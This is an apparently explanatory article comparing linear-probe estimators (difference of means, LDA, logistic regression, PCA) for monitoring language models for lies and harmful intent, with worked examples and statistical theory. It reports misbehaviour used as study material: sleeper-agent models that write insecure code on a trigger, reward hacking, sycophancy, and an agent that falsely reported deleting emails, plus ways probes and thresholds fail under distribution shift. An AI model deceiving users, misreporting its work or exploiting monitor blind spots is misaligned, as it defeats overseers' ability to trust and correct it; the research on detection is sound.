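# Which linear probe generalizes best for detecting lies and harmful intent in language models

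## What a linear probe is and what generalization means here

A linear probe is a simple classifier whose input is the internal numbers of a neural network rather than the network's output. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in 2016 on image-recognition networks. Researchers now use it on language models, the systems behind chatbots, to detect false statements, lies, dangerous requests and planned misbehaviour. Probes are appealing as monitors mostly because a few hundred labelled examples are enough to train one, and running it adds very little computation to running the model.

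Training a probe means choosing one direction in the space of those internal numbers. Statisticians have several standard rules, called estimators, for choosing it, and most of them tend to do well on test examples that resemble the training examples. The lies and harmful requests that a monitor has to detect in use may look quite different from its training examples, so the practical question is which estimator still works when they do. Answering it requires defining both "still works" and "different".

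### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to the numbers in this list. An activation is the values in that list at one layer and one token. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied four base models, in which an activation holds between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers.

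In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for where the model LLaMA-2-13B holds the truth of a whole sentence, using statements such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The model works from left to right, so its activations for these two are identical over "The city of" and first differ at the city's name, simply because the names differ. Marks and Tegmark followed each statement with "This statement is:" and let the model answer. They then replaced activations in the Chicago run, one at a time, with their counterparts from the Toronto run, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Some replacements moved the answer at each of three places, which were the city's name, the sentence's last word and full stop, and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark then looked for a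 representation of truth in the activations over the last word and full stop.

A probe turns such an activation, x, into a single number, the score w·x. It multiplies each number in x by the matching weight in w and adds the products. Suppose activations had only three numbers and w were (0.5, −1, 0). A true statement with the activation (4, 1, 7) would score 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, and a false one with (2, 3, 7) would score 1 − 3 + 0 = −2. Any threshold between −2 and 1 separates them. The third number has no effect on either score because its weight is 0. Similarly, in thousands of dimensions, only the part of a change in x that lies along w affects the score.

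Whoever builds a probe also has to choose which layer and which tokens it reads. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, picked layers by performance on the training data. In one 32-layer model, they chose layer 12 for deception but layer 20 for recognizing high-stakes conversations. A text has many tokens but must get a single score, so the tokens' scores or activations have to be pooled. Common methods are to keep only the last token, average over all of them, take the highest score, or learn a weighting. None of these is best for every task. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, averaging beat the last token on high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread over the whole text. The last token did better on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), where sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies differed mainly in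 their final word.

### Four different targets

People call many of these probes "lie detectors", but the labels behind them mean different things.

The simplest target for a probe is a false statement. Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean only the factual accuracy of simple sentences, and explicitly exclude deception and obedience. If a user tells a model to answer incorrectly and it replies that Paris is in Egypt, the reply is false, but the model is following instructions.

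*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement made by a model that believes it to be false. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes the sky is some other colour. To check belief in its prompted tests, the study kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. This check is sensible but not conclusive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that a prompt can change what a model believes in that context, and that a model playing a deceitful character may not intend to mislead anyone. They focus on a narrower category, strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

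Some lie-detection datasets contain no falsehoods. Bajwa and Poesio trained on pairs in which the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) describes the assistant as either honest or deceptive. In both versions, the assistant then begins the same true fact and is cut off five words before the end. The probed words are identical, so only the context makes one version "deceptive". In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled conduct without any claim about belief, by comparing what AI agents told their users with a log of what the agents had done. One agent ran out of its query quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. The probes in that study ran on a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts that other models had written. They therefore detect misleading reports in the text GLM is reading,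 rather than lies that GLM itself tells.

For harmful requests, the label describes the user's words, and the model need not have done anything yet. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a prompt set that pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" so that alarming words alone don't reveal the label. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found distinct directions for recognizing harm and refusing to help. They report that activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the full prompt, a few formatting tokens later, grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Moving a probe by a few tokens can therefore change what it detects.

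The remaining target is harmful intent in the model's own behavior. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared and then do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. It computed a direction from generic pairs in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. This direction predicted almost perfectly when the models would switch to the harmful behavior. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies activation-based monitoring to reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its training objective instead of doing what the designer wanted.

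### Ranking well and detecting well

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a lie, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 means the probe ranks negatives above positives more often than not.

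A monitor must either flag a text or not, so it needs a threshold as well as a ranking. The threshold is set to give a tolerable false-alarm rate, often 1% of honest texts, and the probe is judged by how many lies score above it. A probe with a high AUROC can still catch few lies at that threshold. Suppose two of 100 honest answers score above all 100 lies, and the other 98 score below them. The AUROC is 0.98, but the probe catches every lie at a 2% false-alarm rate and none at 1%, because a threshold low enough to catch any lie would also flag both of those honest answers.

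Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs (18.9%) at a 1% false-alarm rate and 21 of 37 (56.8%) at 2%. Even these figures make the probe look better than it is, because the false-alarm rate applies to each turn of a conversation and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest 16-turn runs.

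A threshold chosen on one dataset can also fail on new data, even when the probe ranks examples just as well. If a change of format adds the same vector v to every activation, every score moves by the same amount, w·v. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold is now in the wrong place. Real shifts are less uniform, but they also change where the threshold should be. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) rewrote medical statements in different styles and found that for one model the best cutoff on the probe's 0-to-1 output ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The same threshold caught between 19% and 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, because those prompts had lower scores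 overall.

In tests by Cooney and colleagues, one probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 on models told to lie to 0.75 on models trained to lie. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The probe's scores still contained a fair amount of signal, but most of it was lost when the threshold was applied. Published detection rates can be fragile because they also depend on the threshold. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who designed the probe in 2025, reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowers the figure to 73.2%.

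AUROC is still better for comparing estimators. Bajwa and Poesio explain that logistic regression produces scores centred on zero but a raw difference of means does not, so a single threshold can't compare them fairly. But AUROC only measures how well a probe ranks examples, and whoever deploys the probe must still set a threshold on data like their own.

### How test data can differ

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, such as a random fifth set aside from one dataset. They are out-of-distribution when the source, topic, format or kind of lie differs. It is hard to distinguish the estimators by their in-distribution results. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception experiment, three of five probes scored a perfect 1.000 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but the highest score on two outside test sets combined was 0.722.

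"Out-of-distribution" covers changes of very different severity:

| What changes | Training data | Test data | AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Seven medical specialties | Eight other specialties | Falls by 0.03 | Mishra and colleagues |
| Wording | Textbook prose | Patient language, clinical shorthand, casual chat | Falls by 0.10 | Mishra and colleagues |
| Who wrote the text | US medical exam questions | Indian medical exam questions | Falls by 0.21 | Mishra and colleagues |
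| Kind of lie | Same words, deceptive only by context | Same construction; then answers that are themselves deceptive | At best 0.992; then at best 0.706 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Model | A base model | Two models fine-tuned from it | Changes by −0.015 to +0.053 | Tsatsos |

The third row is surprising because both sets are multiple-choice medical exams. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of the Indian questions in the American format, and the AUROC barely changed (0.559 against 0.561), so format is not the cause. A third set of exam questions lowered the same probe's AUROC by only 0.12. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how the Indian examiners wrote their wrong answers, though they did not measure this directly. If they are right, the probe had partly learned how one group of people writes wrong answers.

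The table leaves out some shifts that matter in practice. One is a change in whether the model lies because it was instructed to or because it was trained to. This change hurt the probes in Cooney and colleagues' tests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) adds shifts to very long inputs and to conversations with many turns, based on work on Google's models.

### Why the choice of estimator could matter

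Activations have thousands of dimensions, but training sets often hold only hundreds of examples. Tsatsos used 450 training prompts, and the smallest model's activations had 3,584 dimensions. The activations of 450 prompts span at most 450 dimensions, so w can change in at least 3,134 others without changing any training prompt's score. As a result, some direction almost always separates the training examples perfectly, even if someone assigns the labels at random. That is why Mishra and colleagues also trained a probe on shuffled labels and checked that it failed on held-out facts. Its average AUROC was 0.488.

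The estimators compared here build w only from the training activations, so in their usual forms they put no weight on dimensions that the training examples don't span. They differ in how they weigh the dimensions that the examples do span, where many directions can also fit the training data. If every deceptive example in training follows an instruction to be deceptive, then a direction for "has received such an instruction" fits as well as a direction for "intends to deceive", and only new data can distinguish the two.

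Other choices can affect results more than the choice of estimator. Bajwa and Poesio's logistic regression scored 0.722 on new deception data when they averaged over tokens, but 0.571 when they used the last token. So a comparison of estimators means little unless the layer, pooling and training data stay fixed.

Most linear probes in this literature use one of four estimators. Difference of means uses the direction from one class's average activation to the other's. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts that direction to give less weight to dimensions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. Regularized logistic regression fits weights to predict the training labels, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Methods based on principal component analysis (PCA) find the directions along which activations, or the differences between paired activations, vary most, and either use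 one of these directions as the probe or fit a probe on a few of them.

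## How the four kinds of probe compute a direction

All four estimators start from a table of activations, with one row for each training example, and end with a direction w. Two dimensions are enough to show how they differ. Suppose an activation holds only two numbers. The first is 2 higher on average for true statements than for false ones, and the second has the same average for both, so the difference between the class averages is δ = (2, 0). Statement length has nothing to do with truth here, but it raises or lowers both numbers together, with a variance of 2. Each number also has random noise of its own, with a variance of 1. The within-class covariance, which describes how the numbers vary among statements with the same label, is then

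Σ = [[3, 2], [2, 3]].

Each 3 is the variance of one number (2 from length and 1 from noise). Each 2 is the covariance between the two numbers, which comes only from length.

A direction works well when the gap between the classes' average scores is large compared with the spread of scores inside each class. The gap is w·δ and the variance inside a class is wᵀΣw, so the separation is

d′ = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw).

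If both classes' scores follow bell curves of the same width, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Doubling every weight in w doubles both the gap and the spread, so d′ depends only on the direction of w.

### Difference of means

The formula for the simplest estimator is

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

μ⁺ is the average activation of the positive examples, and μ⁻ is the average activation of the negative examples. In the example, δ points along (1, 0), so the probe uses only the first number. The gap is 2 and the spread is √3, so d′ is 1.15 and the AUROC is 0.79.

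This estimator needs a label for every example but doesn't need pairs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points out that averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the class averages. Pairs can still help, because if every true statement has a false counterpart on the same topic, both classes contain the same mix of topics, and topic largely cancels out of δ.

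Averages also stabilize quickly as pairs are added. Braun computed δ for 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, then measured each result's cosine similarity to the direction from all 500 pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For most behaviours it passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures somewhat overstate the stability because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A stable direction may still be a poor detector, since more data of the same kind would reproduce any bias in the examples.

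### Linear discriminant analysis

LDA multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance:

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

In the example, Σ⁻¹ is [[3, −2], [−2, 3]] divided by 5, and the result points along (3, −2). The second number has the same average for true and false statements, but it reveals length, so the probe can give it a negative weight to subtract length from the first. If length raises both numbers by 1, the LDA score rises by 3 − 2 = 1, while the gap between the classes is 6. With difference of means, the score also rises by 1, but the gap is only 2. LDA's d′ is 1.55 and its AUROC is 0.86.

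The direction (1, −1) cancels length completely, but its d′ is only 1.41 because it adds more of the second number's own noise. LDA balances canceling length against adding that noise, which gives the highest d′ of any direction for this δ and Σ.

Marks and Tegmark also interpret the formula in terms of whitening, which multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2). This removes the correlations within each class and makes the within-class variance 1 in every direction. In the example, whitening turns each class from an ellipse stretched along the diagonal into a circle. LDA is the difference of means in these new coordinates, where the distance between the two class means is 1.55, the same as LDA's d′.

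To estimate Σ, one subtracts each example's class average from it and computes the covariance of the results. This is difficult because Σ is large. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, activations have 4,096 dimensions, so Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer examples than dimensions, as in most of this literature, the estimated Σ has no inverse.

Shrinkage is the usual remedy. It replaces Σ with

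(1 − α)Σ + αvI,

where I is the identity matrix, v is the average variance of a dimension and α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary LDA, and setting it to 1 gives back the difference of means. In the example, v is 3, and α = 0.5 produces the direction (3, −1), with a d′ of 1.41 and an AUROC of 0.84. So the two estimators are really the ends of one scale, and a study that reports "LDA" without its shrinkage has left out something important.

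The correction also depends on which data Σ was computed from. Marks and Tegmark applied it only when they tested a probe on held-out statements from its own training dataset, and used plain δ on every other dataset.

### Regularized logistic regression

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the label is positive:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The number b is an offset that acts as a threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception probes, uses this model as its basic linear classifier. Its difference-of-means probe has no offset, so the paper applies a separate threshold to that probe's score.

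Training looks for the w and b that minimize

average of −log(probability given to the correct label) + λ‖w‖².

The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second is the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ. No formula gives the best w directly, so a computer adjusts it in small steps. At each step, an example affects w in proportion to its error, the difference between its label (1 or 0) and p. Examples that the probe already classifies correctly with confidence therefore have little influence, and those near the boundary or on the wrong side of it have the most. In a difference of means, by contrast, every example in a class counts equally.

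With ample data and a light penalty, logistic regression also gives (3, −2) in the example, because the two classes follow bell curves with the same covariance. The penalty matters much more with little data. A small training set is nearly always perfectly separable, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever, pushing the probabilities closer and closer to 0 and 1. Marks and Tegmark note that the direction then approaches the maximum-margin separator. This boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class, so a handful of examples can determine where it lies.

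A very heavy penalty, by contrast, keeps w so small that p is nearly the same for every example. All members of a class then have nearly equal influence, and the direction approaches δ, the difference of means. The penalty λ thus resembles the shrinkage setting α.

Many studies standardize the activations first, shifting and rescaling each dimension to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), another study of deception probes, did this after averaging the activations over all but the last five tokens of a response. λ = 1 worked best among the penalties it tested. Standardizing affects the result because the penalty depends on the size of the weights. A dimension whose values vary little needs a large weight to influence the score, so the penalty on raw activations restricts such dimensions most. Standardizing removes this difference between dimensions.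 The same λ can therefore restrict a probe more in one study than in another.

Standardizing is much weaker than whitening because it leaves the correlations between dimensions in place. In the example, the difference of means still gives the second number no weight after standardizing, and gives it weight only after whitening.

### Detecting a concept and locating it

Whether (3, −2) is a better answer than (1, 0) depends on what the direction is for. Marks and Tegmark regard the tilt of logistic regression as a weakness. They consider a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it, much like truth and length in the example. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the other feature. It still separates true statements from false ones well, but no longer finds the direction along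 which the model represents truth.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, draw the same distinction more formally. A probe can be the direction perpendicular to the boundary between two classes, which classification needs, or the direction that moves an activation from false to true, which steering needs. These directions are the same only when the other features are perpendicular to the concept. In the example, moving a false statement's activation by (2, 0) gives it the average activation of a true one. Moving it along (3, −2) would also lower the second number, which is unrelated to truth.

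A monitor only has to detect, so the tilted direction is better on data like the training data. But the tilt depends on length still affecting both numbers in the same way.

### Principal component analysis

PCA finds perpendicular directions, called components, without using the labels. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of how neural networks encode data, identifies these components with the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

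In its plainest form, a PCA-based probe is the top component of all the training activations. With equal numbers of true and false statements, their covariance is

S = Σ + ¼δδᵀ,

the within-class covariance plus a contribution from the gap between the classes. In the example, S is [[4, 2], [2, 3]] and the top component is about (0.79, 0.62). Both weights are positive, so the effects of length add up instead of cancelling. One unit of length changes the score by 1.40, nearly as much as the whole gap between true and false statements, which is 1.58. The d′ is 0.71 and the AUROC is 0.69, the worst of the four methods.

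Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, introduced a popular variant called linear artificial tomography. It works as follows:

1. Put each text into a template that brings up the concept, such as one that ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
2. Record the activation at the last token.
3. Group the texts into random pairs, usually between 5 and 128 of them.
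4. Subtract one activation from the other in each pair and normalize the differences.
5. Take the top component of these differences.

Random pairing alone changes little, because the difference between two independent activations has twice the covariance of a single one, and doubling a matrix doesn't change its eigenvectors. In the example, the top component before normalizing would again be (0.79, 0.62). If the method does better than plain PCA, the template is probably the main reason, since it makes the concept account for more of the variance.

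Contrast pairs can be used to find a direction without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) answered yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" both ways. The two versions differ in their last word and in whether the answer is true. To remove the effect of the word, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and did the same for "No". They then took the top principal component of the differences between the two versions as the direction. Classifying answers with this direction gave 70.1% accuracy, averaged over five models and ten datasets, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression with labels and 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers.

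If the two members of a pair in the two-dimensional example share 90% of their variation in length and noise, subtracting one from the other removes most of it. The top component is then about (0.995, 0.10), which is almost the difference of means, and its d′ is 1.08. Good pairs can therefore make up for missing labels, but they don't give the further gain that LDA gets from Σ⁻¹.

The order of subtraction matters because PCA first subtracts the average of its inputs. If every difference were "honest minus dishonest", that average would be δ, and subtracting it would remove the concept PCA is meant to find. Burns and colleagues avoid this problem because "Yes" is the true answer to some questions and the false answer to others. Zou and colleagues, who use pairs of honest and dishonest prompts, reverse the sign of every other difference.

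Even the label-free variants need a few labels to determine which end of a component means "true", because w and −w have the same variance. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a comparison of eight probing algorithms, lists PCA and linear artificial tomography as unsupervised but reports using labels to pick the sign.

Supervised estimators can use contrast pairs too. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) joined the two activations of each pair into one vector of twice the length, and fitted both logistic regression and a difference of means to these vectors. Such a probe needs both versions of every text, both in training and when it is used, so the model has to process each text twice.

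Finally, PCA can filter the activations before another probe is trained. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) standardized the activations of an image-recognition network, kept only the first few components and trained several classifiers on them. *Separating and reintegrating latent variables to improve classification of genomic data* (2020) describes the same procedure with LDA as the second step. The result is still a linear probe. If the columns of V are the retained components and u is the probe fitted to them, the full direction is w = Vu.

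Filtering makes LDA practical with few examples, because with 20 components Σ has 210 distinct entries instead of millions. But it may discard the concept before the labels are used. In the example, keeping only the top component fixes d′ at 0.71, whichever estimator follows. The discarded second component, (0.62, −0.79), has a d′ of 1.20, slightly better than the difference of means.

### When the top component is the concept

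The formula S = Σ + ¼δδᵀ shows that PCA finds a concept only when that concept accounts for more of the variance than anything else in the data. In the example, the gap between the classes adds only 1 to the variance along the first number, while the variance within a class reaches 5 along the diagonal, so the top component mostly follows length. If the gap were ten times larger, it would add 100, and the top component would be almost exactly (1, 0).

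The largest difference between paired statements can change from one token to the next. Schouten and Bloem tested the components of contrast-pair differences in Llama-2-7B on statements about which country a city is in. At the statement's final word, the top component classified 99% of statements correctly. At the full stop right after it, the top component's accuracy was 51%, about chance, while the second component's was 97%. On a set of comparisons, the fourth component did best at the full stop, with 94%. The model's activations there still separated true from false, but other differences between the paired statements had more variance.

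Schouten and Bloem also found a partial fix. They looked for the direction in which the differences within pairs vary most relative to the individual activations, rather than the one in which the differences vary most overall. This raised accuracy at the full stop to 99% for cities and 93% for comparisons. But the members of each pair still have to differ mainly in truth. In a set of questions about cause and effect, the strongest contrast was whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant.

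The share of variance along an LDA direction can differ greatly between models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) collected conversations in which a user pushes back against a correction or a disagreement, and the model either gives in or holds its position. They computed the LDA direction between the two outcomes at the final layer, removed it from the activations and ran PCA on the rest. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, the LDA direction accounted for 0.1% of the variance and the first remaining component for 46.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 84.7% and 13.0%.

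For Llama, the top component of the raw activations must therefore lie close to the LDA direction, so PCA would find sycophancy without any labels. For Gemma, the top component holds at least 46.6% of the variance, so it can't be close to the LDA direction. Yet sycophancy was no harder to detect in Gemma. Logistic regression probes had AUROCs of 0.98 on held-out conversations about facts and 0.93 on those about opinions, compared with 0.91 and 0.92 for Llama.

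The problem is somewhat less severe than the 0.1% figure suggests, because LDA penalizes directions with high within-class variance. In the two-dimensional example, the LDA direction holds 26% of the variance and the difference-of-means direction holds 57%, although both detect the same concept. The difference of means in Gemma may also hold more than 0.1%. But a researcher without labels couldn't tell whether a model was like Gemma or like Llama.

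When the sample is small, a probe's accuracy depends partly on which texts happen to be drawn. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs scored far below average, and they attribute this to random samples in which the top component captured some superficial feature of the texts.

### Data, computing cost and settings

Computing cost is rarely a good reason to prefer one estimator. The most expensive single step is inverting Σ. For 4,096 dimensions, this takes roughly 70 billion multiplications, about as many as a model with 7 billion parameters needs to process ten tokens. Collecting the activations costs far more. The requirements for data and the number of settings differ more:

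| Estimator | Training data | Computation | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Labels; 100 to 150 pairs usually gave a stable direction in Braun's tests | Two averages | None |
| LDA | Labels; more examples than dimensions, or shrinkage | Estimate and invert Σ | Shrinkage α |
| Regularized logistic regression | Labels | Many passes over the data for each λ | λ; whether to standardize |
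| PCA on all activations or random pairs | Labels only for the sign; 5 to 128 pairs for Zou and colleagues | Top eigenvector | Prompt template; which component |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Matched pairs; labels only for the sign | Top eigenvector | How to build the pairs; which component |
| PCA as a filter | Whatever the second probe needs | PCA, then a small probe | Number of components; the second probe's settings |

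Researchers must also choose a layer and tokens for every probe in the table. They normally choose the settings in the last column (α, λ or the number of components) by performance on held-out examples from the training dataset, and the best values there may not be the best for a new kind of lie. Difference of means avoids this risk because it has no such setting.

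## What statistical theory predicts when test data match training data

Choosing a probe's settings on held-out examples makes sense when the probe will later see the same kind of data. Ronald Fisher solved this case in 1936, when he looked for the combination of petal and sepal measurements that best separated species of iris. He maximized d′, the gap between average scores relative to the spread within a species, and the solution is the LDA direction Σ⁻¹δ. This solution assumes that δ and Σ are known, but a probe's builder has only estimates of them, often from fewer examples than dimensions. The ranking of the estimators can then reverse.

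### The best direction when δ and Σ are known

Whitening makes it easy to see why no direction beats Σ⁻¹δ. It makes the spread of the scores the same in every direction, so only the gap matters. The gap is largest along the straight line between the two class averages, which is Σ^(−1/2)δ in these coordinates. Turning that line back into weights for raw activations multiplies it by Σ^(−1/2) again, and the result is Σ⁻¹δ. The highest possible d′ is the length of the line,

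Δ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Statisticians call Δ the Mahalanobis distance between the classes.

The results so far don't require bell curves, but the error rate depends on the shape of the distributions. If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with the same covariance, and equally common, the best threshold lies midway between the two average scores. Each average is then Δ/2 standard deviations from the threshold, so the share of examples on the wrong side is Φ(−Δ/2). No classifier of any kind has a lower error under these assumptions (restated in Lee and Wang, 2012, *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*). In the two-dimensional example of truth and statement length, Δ² is 2.4, so the error is 22%, compared with 28% for the difference of means.

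Logistic regression arrives at the same direction by another route. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) plus a constant. Subtracting the negative class's version from the positive class's cancels the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, because both classes share Σ, and leaves

log odds of a positive label = δᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant.

Logistic regression assumes that the log odds have the form w·x + b. This is exactly true for Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ and δ is the difference between the class means. LDA uses the same w, and an unpenalized logistic regression fit to unlimited data finds the true odds. Marks and Tegmark prove the equivalence in an appendix by first whitening the data. So with enough matched data from such classes, there is no reason to expect LDA and logistic regression to differ.

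### Why the best direction leans away from the concept

A general formula shows when and how strongly LDA tilts away from δ, as it does towards (3, −2) in the example. Suppose each dimension has its own noise with a variance of 1, and one nuisance feature adds a variance of τ along a direction f of length 1. Then

Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to δ − k(f·δ)f, where k = τ/(1 + τ).

The best probe is therefore δ minus a fraction k of the part of δ along the nuisance direction. In the example, length adds a variance of 4 along f = (0.71, 0.71), so k is 0.8. The part of δ along f is (1, 1), so the best probe is (2, 0) − 0.8 × (1, 1) = (1.2, −0.8), which points the same way as (3, −2).

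If the nuisance is perpendicular to δ, f·δ is 0 and there is no tilt, however much the nuisance varies. Otherwise, the tilt grows with τ until the nuisance no longer affects the probe's score, and LDA's advantage over the difference of means grows too. If statement length had ten times the variance, the AUROC of the difference of means would fall from 0.79 to 0.62, while LDA's would fall only from 0.86 to 0.84.

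So far, the nuisance has been uncorrelated with the label. A spurious feature raises a different problem because it is correlated with the label in training and therefore contributes to δ itself.

### Logistic regression usually needs more examples than LDA

With limited data, LDA and logistic regression are no longer interchangeable. LDA estimates the distribution of activations in each class and derives the boundary from those estimates. Logistic regression fits only the odds of class membership given the activations, without modeling how the activations are distributed, so it ignores some useful information if the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance.

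Efron (1975) calculated how much this costs. Any fitted probe makes somewhat more errors than the ideal one, and for both methods this excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples n grows. The relative efficiency of logistic regression is LDA's excess error divided by its own, in the limit of large n. An efficiency of 0.5 means that logistic regression needs twice as many examples to do equally well. Lee and Wang reprint Efron's figures and add their own for the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide margin between the classes. The AUROC column follows from Δ:

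| Δ | Lowest possible error | AUROC | Efficiency of logistic regression | Efficiency of support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.76 | 0.995 | 0.872 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.92 | 0.899 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.98 | 0.641 | 0.541 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.998 | 0.343 | 0.290 |

Logistic regression is almost as effective as LDA when the classes overlap heavily. When the classes are far apart, few examples lie near enough to the boundary to influence the logistic regression fit much, while LDA still uses all of them. Efron concludes that logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as effective as LDA.

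The absolute differences are much smaller than these ratios suggest. With D dimensions and equally common classes, the large-sample formula in Lee and Wang's paper puts LDA's excess error at

(D/n) × φ(Δ/2) × (1/Δ + Δ/4),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For 5 dimensions, 100 examples and Δ = 3, this gives a total error of 7.4% for LDA and 7.8% for logistic regression. Lee and Wang also simulated data with five dimensions and between 50 and 1,000 examples, and the methods came out in the order that the theory predicts.

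LDA's advantage also depends on clean data. Michalek and Tripathi (1980) found that wrong labels and measurement errors hurt both methods, but hurt LDA more than logistic regression. If a share ε of the labels in each class is flipped at random, δ shrinks to (1 − 2ε)δ and the within-class covariance gains a multiple of δδᵀ. Neither change alters the direction of Σ⁻¹δ, so random mistakes mean more examples are needed but don't bias the direction. Mistakes that depend on the content of the examples may bias it.

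Ruizvelasco (1991), in *Asymptotic Efficiency of Logistic-Regression Relative to Linear Discriminant-Analysis*, showed that the relative efficiency is the same for any number of variables. But the calculation holds D fixed while n grows, so Efron's table doesn't apply to activations with thousands of dimensions. For Tsatsos's 450 prompts and 3,584 dimensions, with Δ = 3, the large-sample theory would give LDA an excess error of 112%, which is impossible.

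### Simple rules learn faster

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, studied what happens before the large-sample theory takes over. They compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the dimensions as independent within each class. For continuous data whose variances are the same in both classes, naive Bayes is also a linear probe, with the weights

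wⱼ = δⱼ/sⱼ,

where δⱼ is the difference between the class averages in dimension j and sⱼ is the within-class variance of that dimension. This independence rule is LDA with every correlation in Σ set to zero. If all dimensions have the same variance, it is exactly the difference of means. (Shuffling each dimension's values among examples of the same class and then fitting logistic regression approaches the same direction, since shuffling keeps the averages and destroys the correlations.)

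With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as the independence rule, because it converges to the best linear classifier and the independence rule may not. But Ng and Jordan showed that logistic regression can need a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, D, to get close to its final error. Under certain conditions, the independence rule needs a number proportional only to log D. Increasing D from 4,096 to 8,192 would double a requirement proportional to D but raise one proportional to log D by just 8%. The independence rule can need fewer examples because it estimates the averages and variances of each dimension separately. These estimates become accurate quickly as examples are added, and having more dimensions only slightly raises the chance that one estimate is badly wrong.

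They therefore expected the independence rule to do better on small training sets and logistic regression to overtake it on larger ones. They mostly found this pattern in 15 standard datasets, averaging results over 1,000 random splits. Logistic regression failed to catch up in a few cases, mainly on datasets that may have been too small for it to do so.

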